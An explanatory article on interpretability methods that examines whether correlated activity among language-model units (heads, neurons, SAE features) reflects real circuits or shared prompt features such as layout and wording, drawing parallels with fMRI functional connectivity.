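# Do co-activation correlations in language models reveal shared circuits or shared prompt features? A comparison with fMRI connectivity

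## What a correlation between two parts of a model can mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside such a model produce its predictions, and one of its less computationally demanding methods comes from ordinary statistics. Researchers run the model on many texts, record how active its internal parts are, and work out which parts tend to be active together. They call this tendency *co-activation* and usually measure it with a correlation. They often interpret a strongly correlated group as a mechanism, meaning parts that jointly do some piece of the model's work. This interpretation is sometimes right, but the same correlation also appears when the parts merely respond to something the texts have in common, such as a question-and-answer layout. Neuroscientists who use functional magnetic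 resonance imaging (fMRI) face much the same ambiguity when activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, and they have developed checks for it.

### The parts of a model

A language model processes its input text, called the *prompt*, as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, word fragments or special characters. Most modern language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that interpretability researchers call the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

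Within a layer, *attention heads* move information between token positions, and the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately using many *neurons*. A single neuron often fires for several unrelated things, so researchers also train a separate network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is an *SAE feature*, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular country. *Unit* here means any internal part whose activity a researcher measures, whether neuron, attention head or SAE feature.

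A *circuit* is a set of units and connections that together cause a particular behaviour of the model. The causal part is essential, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in its definition. The standard intervention is *ablation*, which means switching units off or replacing their activity with other values to see what the model then does. A behaviour can have more than one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation.

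Completing a prompt like "The capital of France is" shows how such parts work together. Lv, Chen and Zhang studied this task in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). They used GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and filled 15 prompt templates with 15 countries. They found that head L9H8, in layer 9, copies the country's name to the last token position, where the model makes its prediction. An MLP in a later layer then adds a vector that points towards the name of the capital. Together they work rather like a function, get_capital(X), with the head supplying X.

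### What the number measures

To correlate two units A and B, a researcher runs n prompts and records one activation of each unit per prompt, for instance its highest value. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the activations on prompt i, and ā and b̄ for their averages over all the prompts. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when A and B rise above and fall below their own averages on the same prompts, by proportional amounts. Swapping A and B leaves r unchanged, so r can't show whether A influences B or B influences A. Its value applies only to the prompts used to compute it.

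Two units can have the same correlation r whether or not one affects the other, as two invented cases show. In the first, A drives B, so that b equals 0.8 times a plus some unrelated variation. If a has variance 5 and the unrelated part has variance 1.8, then b has variance 0.64 × 5 + 1.8 = 5, the covariance is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and r = 4/5 = 0.8. In the second, neither unit affects the other. Both respond to a property of the prompt that has variance 4, and each adds unrelated variation of its own with variance 1. The variances are again 5 and the covariance is again 4, so r is still 0.8. More prompts of the same kind would make the estimate of r more precise but would not distinguish the two cases. Switching A off would distinguish them, because B would change only in the first case.

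A prompt property that acts on both units in this way is a *common input*, an upstream cause that drives two units without either affecting the other. Common inputs are widespread in language models because the units of a layer read from the same residual stream and every unit's activity ultimately depends on the prompt.

### Why two units correlate

A high correlation between A and B has at least four possible causes, and the capital prompts can produce all of them. The simplest is that A drives B. If L9H8 writes the country's name more strongly on some prompts than on others, and the later MLP responds more strongly when it does, the two will correlate. Within a single forward pass, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, so if either unit drives the other, the earlier one drives the later one.

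It takes an experiment to find out whether one part of a model drives another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas and those that promote the answer "Austin" weakened.

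Two units can also contribute to the same computation without either influencing the other. In the same experiment, the "Texas" and "capital" features were parallel inputs to the step that produced the answer, and suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small, where another head, L10H0, also copies the country's name to the last position. The two heads' activity could be correlated simply because some names attract more attention than others. A researcher would be right to put both heads in one circuit, but would need more evidence to claim that one influences the other.

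Two units can also be correlated because they read the same content, even if they do different things with it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, describes "subject heads", which respond to the subject of a prompt and extract its attributes whether or not the prompt requires them. On "The capital of France is", one subject head might promote "Paris" while another promotes "French". Both respond to France, so both can be strongly active on the same prompts, even though only the first contributes to the answer.

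Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found the same sharing of content when they grouped co-active SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The main group of China features was identical whether the prompt asked for China's capital or its currency. Their ablations confirmed that the group affects the answer, but co-activation alone could not have shown which later step uses it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem, spurious links between SAE features, which it tentatively attributes to pairs of concepts that often share a sentence in the training data.

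Finally, both units may respond to a *nuisance*, a source of shared variation that is irrelevant to the research question. For example, half of the prompts might read "The capital of France is" and the other half "What is the capital of France? Answer:", with the country changing throughout. If two units have activation 2 whenever the token "Answer" appears and 0 otherwise, their correlation is exactly 1, even though neither responds to the country or its capital. If the researcher drops the prompts without "Answer", both units become constant from prompt to prompt and the correlation disappears. It returns if the researcher correlates over tokens instead of prompts, because both units are active on the "Answer" token and 0 on the rest.

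Some units do respond to a prompt's layout. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to questions about state capitals into 64 clusters, and had language models describe what each cluster responds to. Some descriptions name a city or a state, some the word "capital", and a few mention only the token "Answer". One of the "Answer" clusters tends to suppress direct answers to geography questions, so a unit that responds to layout can affect the output even if layout is a nuisance for the researcher's question. The clustering used each neuron's estimated causes and effects, not plain co-activation, so it isn't direct evidence about correlations.

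A unit that is noise in one study can therefore be the object of another. In a study of capitals, line breaks are just formatting, and units that process lists are a nuisance. But when Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, they found features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break before the second line. Steering those features at the line break changed the word that ended the line, while steering them at other tokens had no effect. If they had removed activity on line breaks as noise, they would have lost this result.

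Xu (2026) clustered attention heads by co-activation in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* and adds a possibility that fits none of these descriptions well. The heads in a group may all contribute a similar signal that the rest of the network compensates for, so removing the group does no harm and may even help. In one of Xu's five tests, switching a group off improved the model's predictions.

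### Circuits that a correlation misses

Two parts of a model can also belong to the same circuit and have a low correlation. The formula for r divides by how much each unit varies, so r is undefined if either unit is equally active on every prompt. For example, a feature might be active whenever a prompt asks for a capital. If every prompt in the set does so, the feature may hardly vary, even though the model could not answer without it. Adding prompts about currencies would make the feature vary more, so it could then correlate with other features.

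Researchers also discard such units on purpose. Deng and colleagues dropped every feature that fires on more than 1% of the tokens in a large body of text, because features that are active in many unrelated contexts are hard to interpret. Discarding such units could remove a considerable part of a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Under one of their two scoring methods, components that appeared in all 1,000 circuits made up an average of 38.5% of each circuit. Some of these components may well vary too little in activity to correlate with anything, although a component can matter in every example without being equally active in each.

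Units can also feed the same step in a model without being positively correlated, if they are active on different prompts. For example, a model might have 15 features, one per country, each fully on for its own country's prompts and off for the others. All of them feed the same capital-finding step, but no two are active together. If each country has the same number of prompts, the correlation between any two features is −1/14, or about −0.07. A researcher looking for strong positive correlations would not group them together.

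Backup units are harder still to identify, because they act mainly when something else fails. The best-documented case comes from GPT-2 small and a different task, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that switching off all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. They also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations and gradients as an irrelevant unit, and the same lack of effect when ablated alone. A correlation uses only activations, so it cannot distinguish the two in such cases.

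In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use a standard puzzle about causation to explain the difficulty. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so a test that removes her throw finds no effect, even though her throw broke the bottle. The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored groups of heads without allowing for compensation, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads, which normally perform the task, scored 0.14. When they held downstream units at their normal values to prevent compensation, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. (The 0.74 also suggests that GPT-2's backups are not entirely silent in the intact model.) So ablation can miss a circuit too, if the researcher removes one part and lets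 the rest adjust.

### The same problem in fMRI

An fMRI scanner tracks neural activity indirectly, through the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows the activity by some seconds and is measured in small blocks of brain tissue (voxels). Researchers correlate the signals of two regions over time and call the result *functional connectivity*. According to *Mechanisms of hemispheric specialization*, a review of connectivity research, such a correlation is compatible with influence in either direction, mutual influence, or a third variable that acts on two functionally unrelated regions. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* points out that pairwise Pearson correlation is still by far the most common measure in the field. It mixes direct links with many indirect and confounded ones. The problem is worse when people perform a task in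 the scanner, because several regions react strongly to the same external stimuli, as *Pro-cognitive drug effects modulate functional brain network organization* notes. A picture on the screen can make two brain regions correlate much as the token "Answer" makes two units correlate in a model. Some fMRI researchers keep only the correlation that recurs when the same stimulus returns, while others remove the average response to the stimulus and study what is left.

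## How co-activation is measured in language models

A researcher who groups a model's units by co-activation must choose which units to record, what to correlate them over, which statistic to use, how strong a link must be to count, and how to turn links into groups. These choices help determine whether the groups reflect connections between units or only something in the text. Two studies that both report "functional connectivity" in a language model may have measured quite different things.

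### Units and samples

Researchers have correlated SAE features, attention heads and the individual numbers in a model's internal vectors. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with 24,576 features for each layer of the same model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, which gave more than 6 billion pairs. Features have the advantage that each tends to have one meaning. A single head often does several unrelated things, and a correlation between two heads doesn't show which of those things they have in common.

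The choice of samples matters just as much. A researcher can take one measurement per token within a single prompt, one per token across a large body of text, or one per prompt, and the resulting correlations can be very different. Suppose one feature fires only on the token "China", and another fires only on the last token of the prompt, where it promotes the answer "Beijing". In a 32-token prompt, they never fire together, and their correlation across tokens is −1/31, or about −0.03. If the researcher instead runs ten prompts, each about a different country, and records each feature's highest activation on each prompt, both features are high on the China prompt and zero on the other nine, so their correlation is 1. Attention heads move information between positions, so the first feature may well cause the second to fire, and a correlation over tokens would miss this connection.

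Measuring co-activation over a large, varied body of text avoids tying the result to one task. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) proposes mapping the correlations between attention heads' activity over such text, and compares this to scanning a person at rest. It adds a second map, computed from the model's weights alone, of how strongly each head writes into the directions that a later head reads. The two maps can differ because weakly connected heads can still respond to the same text.

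### Statistics, thresholds and groups

The Pearson correlation uses the strength of each activation, while other statistics use only whether a unit is active, so the researcher has to define "active". Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active when it reached 20% of its own maximum. They computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They also computed "necessity", the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier one was active too, and "sufficiency", the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later one was active too.

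The same pair of features can score very differently on these statistics. Suppose the earlier feature is active on 1,000 tokens of a large corpus and the later one on 100, all of them among the 1,000. Necessity is 1, sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are 0.1, and the phi coefficient (the Pearson correlation of two on/off variables) is about 0.32. A researcher would therefore consider the pair strongly linked by necessity but not by Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues used necessity to find features that behave roughly like an AND gate. For example, a feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two features in the previous layer were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

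In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared five such measures on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block. Every measure produced a group of features that fire on code and mathematics. With three groups instead of two, the English-language features split mainly into one group for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The groups were also far more separated in the model's activation space than chance would explain. But the groups follow document type, and two features can fire in the same block simply because it contains code, so the result is weak evidence that features in a group affect one another.

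Researchers then apply a threshold to choose which links to keep. A fixed threshold, such as r above 0.9, may leave no links, while a proportional one, such as the strongest 1%, always produces a network, even from pure noise. All these statistics are also calculated for two units at a time, without accounting for the other units. Ising couplings and regression-based discovery methods are meant to correct this.

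The last step is to group the linked units. The simplest rule puts two units in the same group if any chain of links joins them, even though units joined this way can be dissimilar. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62, and units four such links apart can in principle be negatively correlated. Balcells and colleagues instead used community detection, and Li and colleagues used spectral clustering. Both methods look for sets of units with many strong links inside the set and few to the outside. Xu's study of attention heads also began with clusters. In spectral clustering, the researcher usually sets the number of groups in advance, so the method will divide the units into that many groups even if the model has no such divisions.

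### Groups of features from a single prompt

Deng and colleagues (ACL 2026) made all these choices to find groups they could test by intervention. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. In each prompt, the model had to apply a *relation* to a *concept*, such as giving the capital (relation) of China (concept), after three solved examples. The prompt about China's capital first gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, in sentences like "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and ends with the unfinished "The capital city of China is".

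For each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token. They then correlated each of these features with every feature kept in the next layer, over the tokens of that one prompt, and drew a link wherever r exceeded 0.9. The links run from the earlier layer to the later one, but this direction comes only from the order of the layers, because correlation is symmetric. Next they applied the 1% density filter mentioned earlier and dropped any feature left without links. The remaining features formed groups joined by chains of links, which they call components.

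Deng and colleagues ablated each component in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Two or three components per prompt typically had a much larger effect than the rest, and most had little effect. A correlation above 0.9 was therefore a poor guide to whether a component affected the answer, and ablation was needed to find the ones that did.

The effects of those few components were often easy to interpret. On the prompt about China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the China component changed its top predictions to Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), which suggests that the model still had the information that the answer was a capital but had lost which country it belonged to. Ablating the capital component instead produced scattered predictions, including "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

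Deng and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards a different answer. They ablated the component for one concept in the prompt and amplified the component for another, for example replacing China with Nigeria to try to get "Abuja". They did this for three tasks: facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 English words into three languages, and five transformations of 8 English verbs, such as the past tense or an antonym. The model answered every question correctly before the intervention. The table shows how often it gave the intended new answer afterwards.

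| What the intervention replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The averages for verbs combine very different success rates. Replacing the relation worked 81% of the time when the new relation was "first letter" and 31% when it was capitalisation, but it never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model may have no fixed set of features that promotes suitable synonyms or antonyms, because many different words can be suitable. Some verbs were also much harder to steer than others, and steering towards or away from "possess" succeeded only 6% of the time.

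The verb components were also less specific than the country components, so testing only countries would have made the method look much better. Ablating components for country facts left the model's accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation, and it still answered questions about other countries and facts correctly. Ablating verb components reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

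These success rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength separately for each task, using the value with the highest success rate. In the country task, the best strength gave 96% success, but doubling that strength gave 54%. They also chose the components by hand, with different rules for different tasks. In the country task they picked the components whose ablation changed the answer in the most sensible way, and in the other tasks they merged several components that seemed relevant. The features' published descriptions were of limited help, since no component from the prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain.

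### What the controls rule out

Deng and colleagues used three safeguards against features that respond to something other than the concept or relation. One of these, the density filter, removes features that are active in many kinds of text, such as a feature for full stops. It does not remove features that are rare in ordinary text but active in every prompt of the experiment. A feature for lists of geographical facts could easily fall below the filter's 1% limit.

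For countries and translations, they also kept only the part of a component that recurred across prompts. The China component contains only the features shared by the prompts about China's capital, currency and language, which excludes features tied to the wording of a single question. But all three prompts put "China" in the fourth statement, after the same three example countries, so a feature that fires on whichever country comes fourth would remain in the component. Finding such a feature would require comparing the China component with the Nigeria component.

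The intersection is a weaker control for relations. Every prompt used to find the capital component contains the words "The capital city of", so features that respond only to that phrase recur just as reliably as features that help retrieve a capital. Verbs usually had no such control, because steering worked best with the components from each individual prompt.

As a third safeguard, Deng and colleagues found the components with the three-example prompts but tested the steering on direct questions, such as "Q: What is the capital city of China? Answer directly (two words max). A:". The high success rates for countries therefore can't depend on the layout of the original prompts, which is good evidence that the components carry information the model uses in more than one format. However, the new questions still contain the phrase "capital city of", so they test layout more than vocabulary.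 The steering experiments also tested only the intervention, since they did not require the same features to correlate again in the new format.

### Two features on one token

A correlation over the tokens of a short prompt has a further weakness, which is purely arithmetical. Suppose that a prompt has T tokens and that features A and B are both silent except on one token, the same for both, where A has activation p and B has activation q. Their averages are p/T and q/T. The sum of the products of their deviations is pq(1 − 1/T), and the sums of their squared deviations are p²(1 − 1/T) and q²(1 − 1/T). So

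r = pq(1 − 1/T) / √[ p²(1 − 1/T) × q²(1 − 1/T) ] = 1

The correlation is 1 whatever p, q and T are, and whether or not A and B have any connection. For example, A could represent the country China and B could respond to words that begin with "Ch". The word "China" occurs once in the prompt about its capital, so both features would fire once and their correlation would pass the threshold of 0.9. If B also fired equally strongly on one other of the prompt's roughly 32 tokens (counting each word and full stop as one token), r would drop to about 0.70 and the link would disappear, even though the connection between A and B had not changed.

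If every feature Deng and colleagues kept were active on a single token, the method would produce one component per token before the density filter, regardless of how the model works. Each token would have five features per layer, all perfectly correlated with its five in the next layer, which makes 25 links per token and 800 for each pair of adjacent layers. Real features are less confined to single tokens, partly because the prompt repeats words such as "capital" four times. But a component for "China" is what one would expect if several features responded to the same word.

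The ablations only partly resolve this. If a researcher removes most of what the model represents about the token "China", the model should stop giving answers about China, even if none of the removed features affects another. So the experiments show that the features in a component jointly matter for the answer, but not that they affect one another. To test a link between two features, the researcher would have to suppress one and check whether the other changes.

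Deng and colleagues show that intervening on a whole component works better than intervening on only its most influential feature. With the single feature, the success rates for countries fell from 96%, 93% and 90% to 83%, 83% and 75%. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over many features. That may be right, but intervening on a whole component also disturbs the model more, which could account for some of the extra success.

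Longer text samples make correlation estimates more reliable. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation may be spurious if two features fire together fewer than about ten times, and sparse features need a lot of text to reach that count. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, at least 96% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. More text would also separate a feature for China from one for words starting with "Ch", because the corpus would include "Chicago" and "cheese", but it wouldn't separate two features that both represent China.

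### One signal in adjacent layers

Even a reliable correlation between features in adjacent layers may not reflect any computation. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information that an early layer writes can remain there for many layers. SAEs trained on those layers will tend to find the same information, so several correlated features may be repeated measurements of one signal.

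The earlier and later features can stay strongly correlated even if the layer between them changes the signal a little. If the earlier feature's activation is a, the later one's is roughly a + u, where u is what the layer adds in the same direction. When u is uncorrelated with a and has v times the variance of a, the correlation between the two activations is r = 1/√(1 + v), which stays above 0.9 as long as v is below about 0.23.

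Balcells and colleagues found many such chains in GPT-2 small. One consists of six features for panic and fear, in layers 0 to 5, each correlated with the next at 0.96 or more. How common these chains are depends on the criterion. With a threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features had no counterpart in the adjacent layer, and in later layers about 80% had none. By contrast, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that residual-stream vectors at adjacent layers are more similar in larger models, so the problem may well grow with scale.

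Eight of the ten country components that Deng and colleagues found begin in the first layer, and the China component extends through nearly all layers. Some of its links may join parts of a computation, but a "China" signal carried along the residual stream would produce the same pattern. Relation components are concentrated in later layers, which fits the idea that the model works out abstract relations later, and a carried signal would not explain why they start so late.

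Ablation is less decisive here than usual because it can reveal a real causal connection between two features even when the layer between them does nothing. Suppressing the earlier feature weakens the later one, which depends on what the earlier one represents. Balcells and colleagues ablated features and found that the Pearson correlation was only weakly related to the size of the effect. They still think it more plausible than not that a later feature fires because of the earlier one, but they advise treating their map as primarily correlational.

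### Correlations that predict performance

Some researchers use correlations to predict how well a model will perform rather than to find a mechanism. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call their method graph probing in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They gave models about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens each. For each text, they measured how strongly every pair of "neurons" within one layer correlated across the tokens. "Neurons" here are the individual numbers in the layer's vector (768 in GPT-2 small), not the neurons inside the MLP. The researchers then trained a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate the text's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, from the correlations alone.

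In three small models, the better of two kinds of probe that used correlations explained about 90% of the variation in perplexity on new texts, compared with less than 45% for probes that used activations. The correlations still explained more than 60% when only the strongest 1% of links were kept. Results were comparable in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The correlations contain information about how well the model predicts a text, but this doesn't mean that the model uses them. A repetitive text, for example, could both change the correlations and be easy to predict. Text length could also play a part. Chance correlations between unrelated units are typically about 0.06 in size over 256 independent samples and 0.03 over 1,024, so a probe might be able to estimate a text's length from its correlations. Models usually predict longer texts better because they have more context. The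 comparison with activations is also uneven, since a layer with 768 activations has nearly 590,000 entries in its correlation matrix.

Zheng and colleagues intervened on Qwen2.5 models of five sizes by setting to zero the 1% of units in a middle layer with the strongest overall links, which they call hubs. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 45% to 70%. Zeroing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the most active units reduced it by at least 20%, but by less than zeroing the hubs did. The hubs are therefore important to the model, but the experiment doesn't show that their correlations are. A unit that many later parts of the model use could be both highly correlated with other units and essential.

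The hubs also seem to depend little on the task. In two of the smaller models, nearly 40 of the 50 strongest hubs were hubs in every text. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the correlations for each of ten academic subjects, the resulting maps correlated with one another at more than 0.9. Mathematics and physics correlated more strongly with each other (above 0.98) than either did with law (below 0.95), so content has some influence, but most of the pattern is the same whatever the input. A researcher looking for the circuit behind one behaviour would have to remove this common pattern first.

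### Functional networks borrowed from fMRI

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, a standard technique in brain imaging. It treats the recorded signals as mixtures of a few sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Each source has a time course and a set of weights that describe how strongly each unit follows it. The units with large weights for a source form a network. Unlike clustering, this allows a unit to belong to several networks.

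Liu and colleagues applied it to the outputs of all MLPs in three models, using news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They extracted ten template networks from a pooled set of texts and looked for them in individual new texts. They counted a match if the units shared by two networks made up more than 20% of all the units in the two combined. This threshold is lenient, as two networks of 30 units reach 20% when they share only 10. In GPT-2 most templates recurred often, but in Qwen2.5-3B only a few did, and in ChatGLM3-6B there were hardly any matches. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models have more finely divided functions and that ten components are too few to capture them. It is also possible that the networks are less stable in larger models.

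The interventions gave mixed results. Fine-tuned GPT-2 sorted news articles into categories with 86% accuracy. Switching off one network of 36 units reduced this to 57%, but switching off any one of six other networks reduced it by less than three percentage points. Switching off all ten networks, which contain less than 2% of the units, reduced accuracy to 56%, whereas switching off a random 15% of units left it at 85%. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off all ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on five of seven tests. One of those five tests was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

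This is evidence that some of the networks contain units the model needs to function. It is weak evidence about circuits for particular behaviours, because a model that can no longer produce coherent text will fail every test. Random units are also a weak control. Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing the most active units reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random ones. A fairer control would use units that match the networks in activity as well as number.

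### Contrasting prompts with and without the task

An earlier method addressed the question of circuits more directly by building a comparison into the prompts. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that work together on a task. Their positive examples were prompts such as "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", which the model should complete with "Sam". The negative examples were identical except that a third person, Andrej, gives the model away, so neither Elon nor Sam is clearly the right answer.

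One method averages each attention head's output over all token positions, then uses a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reduce it to a single code, the index of the SAE's most active feature. For every pair of heads, it counts the combinations of codes that occur in positive examples and never in negative ones. Combinations that come from wording shared by both sets of prompts occur in both, so they are not counted. Heads that appear in many of the highest-scoring pairs become the predicted circuit. A simpler version scores each head separately by how many of its codes are unique to the positive examples.

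O'Neill and Bui compared their results with circuits that other researchers had already identified for three tasks. Their method identified the known parts better than three existing methods in every comparison but one, and took seconds instead of hours. They also tested a predicted circuit of 40 heads by replacing the output of the other 104 with their output on corrupted prompts. The model's margin in favour of the right name was 3.62, against 3.55 for the intact model and −2.23 for random sets of 40 heads. This shows that the selected heads are enough to perform the task even when the other heads carry misleading information. However, O'Neill and Bui chose the cut-off for the circuit by comparing it with the known circuit, which a researcher studying a new behaviour could not do.

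How well the method worked also depended heavily on the choice of negative examples, which have to resemble the positive ones closely without activating the circuit. Even the pair above differs in more than the task, because only the positive prompt repeats a name. A head that responds to any repeated word would therefore count as part of the circuit, whether or not the model uses its output to choose "Sam".

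## What prompts share besides their content

Fifteen prompts about fifteen countries can still have the same wording, punctuation and opening token, and nearly the same length. A property like this creates a correlation between two units if both respond to it and it varies across the sampled prompts or tokens.

### Pooling two templates

Suppose a researcher writes half the prompts in the form "The capital of France is" and half as questions ending in "Answer:", with the same countries in each half. Units A and B both average 3 on the first template and 5 on the second. Within each template, each unit has a standard deviation of 1 and the two are uncorrelated.

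Over all the prompts, each unit averages 4. Both are typically 1 below that average on the first template and 1 above it on the second, so their covariance is 1. Each unit has a variance of 2, half from variation within the templates and half from the difference between them. The pooled correlation is therefore 1/2 = 0.5, although the correlation within either template is zero. In general, if both averages shift by d within-template standard deviations,

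r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

Here d is 2. A shift of 1 gives r = 0.2, a shift of 4 gives 0.8, and a shift of 6 gives 0.9.

Pooling can also hide a real relationship. If A and B correlate at 0.5 within each of two templates, but the second raises A and lowers B by 2 standard deviations each, the pooled correlation is −0.25.

When the two groups differ in size, p(1 − p)d² replaces d²/4, where p is the fraction of samples in one group. If only 10% of the prompts use the second template, a shift of 2 gives r = 0.26 instead of 0.5. The two groups can also be short and long prompts, or first tokens and later tokens.

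### Wording and layout

The words of a template activate their own features, and attention heads can carry information about those words to later positions, including the last one, where researchers often measure activity. Templates can differ only slightly. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) gives four layouts for the same question that differ in spacing, delimiters, capitalisation and structure but keep the same content and possible answers.

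Prompts differ more when they come from different datasets. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B questions from three benchmarks, 250 from each, intended to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They trained a linear classifier to identify the type of reasoning from the model's activations on the last token of the prompt. The classifier was always right at layer 32 of 40. But the benchmarks also differed in vocabulary and layout, and the abduction questions offered two answers instead of four.

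Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the model's response from the activations. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, and they conclude that format explained the whole separation. The test can't support that conclusion, because each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark. Removing the benchmark's identity therefore also removes the type of reasoning, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the types perfectly. Their steering experiment is better evidence, because pushing the activations from one type towards another had no significantly greater effect than pushing them in random directions. In co-activation studies, units that are all more active on one benchmark may be responding to its reasoning or to its layout, and data with only one benchmark for each type of reasoning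 can't separate the two.

Texts that express the same content in different forms come closer to separating content from form. A 2026 experiment on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B used sets such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" to identify specialist SAE features, which fire on one kind of text, such as arithmetic in symbols, and rarely on other topics. The specialists followed syntax more than meaning. Between two forms of the same topic, their average Jaccard similarity was 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma. (Two lists of five features have a similarity of 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.25 if they share two.) About a third of the pairs had no specialist in common. The selection method did not cause this low overlap, because it did not penalise features for firing on several forms of a topic.

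When the comparison included all the features in GPT-2 small, texts on the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, against 0.14 for texts on different topics. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. So the model's overall activity reflected meaning, even though its most selective features mostly reflected form. The texts were very short, and for one category the "forms" were French, Spanish and German, so the result may not hold for ordinary prompts.

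### Answer format and chat markers

The format of the answer can affect a model's activity more than the task does. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied *function vectors*. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples in the prompt. To find these heads, they took prompts with scrambled examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, using open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts.

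Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts (cosine similarity close to 0). Within one type of format, vectors for different relations had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Format also changed how the vectors affected the model's output. When Opiełka and colleagues added the antonym vector from English open-ended prompts while the model was processing "salty", the probability of "sweet" rose by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

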